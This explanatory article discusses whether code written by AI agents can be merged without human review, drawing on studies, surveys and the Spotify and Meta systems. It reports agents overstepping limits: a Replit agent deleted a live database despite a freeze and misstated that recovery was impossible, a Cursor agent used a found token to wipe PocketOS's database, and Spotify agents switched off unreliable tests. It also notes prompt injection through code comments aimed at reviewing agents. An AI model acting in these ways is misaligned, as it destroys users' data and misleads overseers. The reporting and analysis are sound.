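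Even a complete log can't show whether the help was necessary. To find out, the team could randomly select half of its next 200 tasks and forbid anyone to step in on them. If the agent completed 55 of these 100 tasks correctly, but only 40 of the 100 where help was allowed without receiving any, then people probably stepped in on some tasks that the agent would have completed alone.

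## When can code be merged without a person reading it?

Even when nobody steps in during an agent's run, a person usually reads the finished change before merging it. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that for most changes this step is no longer worth the time. Monperrus is a software researcher in Stockholm who also worked on the experiment in which 48 programs by coding agents failed on many of the same inputs. The argument, published in June 2026, has three premises:

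- Agents can do everything that code review is for, more cheaply than people. They can find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge within a team and keep its members aware of changes.
- People give agents' code little real scrutiny. They approve it because it looks right and the tests pass.
- Agents write code faster than people can read it, so compulsory review holds everything up.

Monperrus therefore wants an independent agent to review most changes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and anything that depends on requirements no agent has seen.

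### Can agents do a reviewer's job?

Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, where the best agents resolve more than 80% of the tasks. But SWE-bench measures whether an agent can write a fix that passes tests, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected most of the passing fixes they reviewed.

How well models review code depends heavily on the knowledge needed to spot the bug. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude found textbook bugs in five short functions on every attempt, including a missing century rule in a leap-year function. When spotting a bug required knowledge of the subject area, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function calculated rates with the wrong interpolation method. In all five runs, Claude flagged an unrelated assumption about sorting but called the code correct.

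Monperrus makes an exception for unknown requirements, which relies on the reviewing agent to ask for help when it is uncertain. But an agent that doesn't know a requirement exists has no reason to be uncertain.

Monperrus also accepts that an agent may overlook the kinds of fault it tends to write, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. This would help, but only to a degree, since different models often miss the same faults. A malicious contributor could also hide an instruction in a code comment telling the agent to approve the change. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this attack, which doesn't work on human reviewers.

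### How carefully do people review?

The second premise has more support. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft from 2013 and 2015, which found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep logical errors.

People may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient in general.

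The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also notes that the shift is small, a quarter of a standard deviation.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of GitHub projects, the share of merged agent changes that no person had reviewed fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026. This looks like the opposite of the trend above, but both could be real, because more changes might get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely. The share for human-written changes was also about 14%, so merging code that nobody else has read is not new.

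A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and managers how they review AI-written code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports the results:

| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging | 82% |
| They understand the intent but not every detail | 58% |
| They mostly check that the code runs and passes tests | 11% |
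| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider impact | 18% |
| Agents review code that those same agents wrote | 47% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |

The 82% and the 47% are compatible, since a company can use both kinds of review. But we can infer little from the 82% about how thorough the human reviews are. Both figures are also based on people's impressions, and only 325 people finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which paid for the survey, sells automated review, so it benefits if manual review looks inadequate.

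A reviewer who knows only what the code is meant to do can still be useful. For example, anyone who had read the client's full request for Devin's Upwork job could have seen, without checking any code, that it called for instructions. People also catch some bugs that agents miss, as they did in Yang and colleagues' tests at Microsoft.

There is some tension in Monperrus's wish to keep human review for high-risk changes, since review that provides no real assurance can't protect them. The proposal makes sense only if people review better when they have less to read. Many of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied would agree, since they blame shallow reviews on workload, but nobody seems to have measured how much a lighter load would help.

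### More code than people can read

The workload has grown. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change a person merges at Meta has roughly doubled in length in a year, and that each developer produces 51% more changes. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

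This makes it impractical to read everything with equal care, but companies still have to decide which changes to leave unread. In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. Willison (2026) argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. A team could spend that time running the software or improving its tests.

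### Who understands the code and who answers for it?

Review also teaches people how their software works. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and forum threads, and built a theory from what practitioners wrote. In that theory, shallow review leaves a team with code that nobody fully understands, which makes the code harder to repair. One practitioner wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." The theory also holds that reviewers get less practice, so their later reviews are worse.

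Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory to test, based on what people believe. Monperrus replies that agents can explain any change on request, and that teams can share knowledge through mentoring and pair programming. But an explanation only helps if somebody reads it, and reading it takes up some of the time that skipping review saves. The loss of shared knowledge probably matters little when an agent deletes unused code and much more when it designs a payment system.

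Accountability is a separate problem, because laws and company rules generally assume that a named person made the decision. LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and software merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. A company can settle the question by naming someone in advance, but that person also needs to be able to act when something breaks. Meta lets engineers skip human review only if, among other conditions, they belong to an on-call rotation, a group whose members take turns handling urgent problems.

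### Spotify's background agents

Spotify lets agents work unattended on a large scale, although people still review much of the agents' code. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) and several later posts titled *Background Coding Agents* describe the system, called Honk. An engineer writes one prompt, and agents apply it to hundreds or thousands of code repositories. Typical jobs include replacing an outdated language feature, upgrading to a library version that breaks existing code, moving to new interface components and editing configuration files.

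In the 2025 version, a run worked like this:

1. The agent received the prompt and the code in a container with almost no access to other systems. Spotify gave it a short list of permitted commands and did not let it push code to the shared repositories.
2. The agent edited the code and called a tool named "verify". This tool chose suitable checks for the repository, ran them and returned a short list of errors. They included formatting the code, building the program and running its tests.
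3. A second model compared the change with the original prompt and could veto it.
4. If the change passed every check, software outside the agent opened a pull request. The usual review and merging process followed.

The judging model vetoed about a quarter of several thousand sessions, usually because the agent had gone beyond its instructions, for example by reorganising unrelated code or switching off unreliable tests. Agents corrected their work after about half of the vetoes, so roughly one session in eight ended with an unresolved veto. Spotify had not yet tested the judge, so nobody knew how many of the vetoes were right.

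Many of the judge's rejections were apparently wrong. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify employees, says the judge was too rigid and blocked valid changes. As the models improved, Spotify removed it and relied on verification steps in the prompts instead.

Spotify's engineers rank three ways an agent's run can fail. They consider a missing pull request a minor annoyance, because a person can do the job by hand. A pull request that fails the automated tests is more frustrating, since someone has to decide whether to rescue it. The worst outcome is a change that passes every test but does the wrong thing. Reviewers have trouble spotting it when similar changes affect thousands of components.

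Good tests matter most for preventing that outcome, but some of Spotify's repositories have few. In one project, Spotify had to move about 1,800 data pipelines off two old datasets. In two of the three pipeline frameworks, repositories rarely had tests the agent could run, so the teams that owned the code tested the changes by hand before merging. The project produced 240 merged pull requests. The engineers gave up using agents for the third framework, where code varied too much between teams to describe in one prompt.

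Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most of them merged with no person involved. This figure covers more than Honk's work, because the maintenance system ran on fixed scripts for years before it used agents. In March 2026 Honk was producing about 1,000 merged changes every ten days, and at that rate 2.5 million would take about 68 years. InfoQ mentions automatic merging of agents' work only as a possibility for documentation changes.

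### Merging without a reader at Meta

Meta has gone further. By the time of Adams and colleagues' paper, its RADAR system had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. These include changes from fixed scripts and people as well as agents.

RADAR excludes some code, such as open-source projects and software covered by US financial-reporting law. A statistical model estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident in the live product, and only changes with low scores continue. A language model then reads the code and must be at least 80% confident, on its own scale, that every part of the change is safe. If an agent wrote the change, the set of instructions that produced it must also have caused no incidents in the past 60 days. After approval, an agent's change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

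Projects reverted RADAR-accepted changes a third as often as other changes, and these changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the usual rate. RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so these figures don't show that removing the human reader made the code safer. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause 40% of the incidents, so an unflagged change would be 13.5 times less likely to cause an incident than a flagged one, even if review had no effect.

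Meta's experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. They were assessing their own company's system with hindsight, and engineers may have fixed other faults without declaring an incident. Still, RADAR is the best evidence so far that a company can merge many routine changes without a person reading them, though it doesn't show whether this would work for larger changes or at companies without Meta's tests and monitoring.

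### When does a review pay for itself?

Monperrus argues that review now costs more than it is worth for routine changes, but does not estimate what the defects cost. Let p be the chance that a change contains a defect, r the share of defects that a reviewer catches, D the cost of a defect and C the cost of the review. Ignoring other benefits, such as shared knowledge, review pays when

p × r × D > C

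Suppose that 3% of changes have a defect and a reviewer catches half of them. A review is then worth up to $30 if a defect would cost $2,000, and up to $3,000 if it would cost $200,000. A half-hour review by an engineer at $100 an hour costs $50, so it saves money only if a defect would cost more than about $3,300.

Better automated checks lower p. If a reviewing agent removes two thirds of the defects first, 1% of changes still have one. The remaining defects are probably harder to find, so let's say a person catches only 20% of them. Reading a change is then worth $4 if a defect costs $2,000 and $400 if it costs $200,000. Monperrus's conclusion therefore holds for cheap mistakes even if people review fairly well, but fails for expensive mistakes even if people review poorly.

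D depends largely on how quickly someone can notice the defect and undo it. A wrong colour on a web page does little harm if an engineer can restore the old version in five minutes. But restoring the old code doesn't bring back money sent to the wrong account or make a leaked password secret again.

Staged release reduces D by giving a change to a few users first. Imagine that a defect would cost $200,000 if it reached everyone. The company releases the change to 1% of users, and its monitoring catches 80% of defects at that stage, at a cost of $2,000 each. The average cost falls to

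0.8 × $2,000 + 0.2 × $200,000 = $41,600

With the original 3% and 50%, review is now worth $624 instead of $3,000. Nearly all of that value comes from the defects that monitoring misses. The bug in `is_leap` could be one of them, since no trial with current dates would expose it before 2100.

Few companies can fill in this formula, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users. A team that merges some changes unread could estimate p by having people carefully read a random sample of them afterwards. If they found no defects in 300 changes, the rate of detectable defects would probably be below 1%. But if the readers miss half of all defects, the true rate could be nearly 2%.

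### Two deleted databases

Agents can also do damage without merging anything. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build applications by describing them. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

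Replit's system did not enforce the freeze; if it had, the command would have failed. Development work also had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of why it ran the command, as is any model's account of its own behaviour.

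A similar accident in April 2026 hit PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had been working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.

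The database was on Railway, the hosting service that Devin had struggled with a year earlier. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a deletion command. The token gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Someone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a command sent directly to Railway's servers took effect at once.

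TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS founder Jer Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model. He also complained that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Railway later recovered the database from copies it kept elsewhere. We don't know why the agent deleted the database, but a token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to undo.

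Reading every pull request would not have prevented either company's accident, because each agent acted directly on a live system. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletion commands from any source, so the delay also protects customers from their own mistakes.
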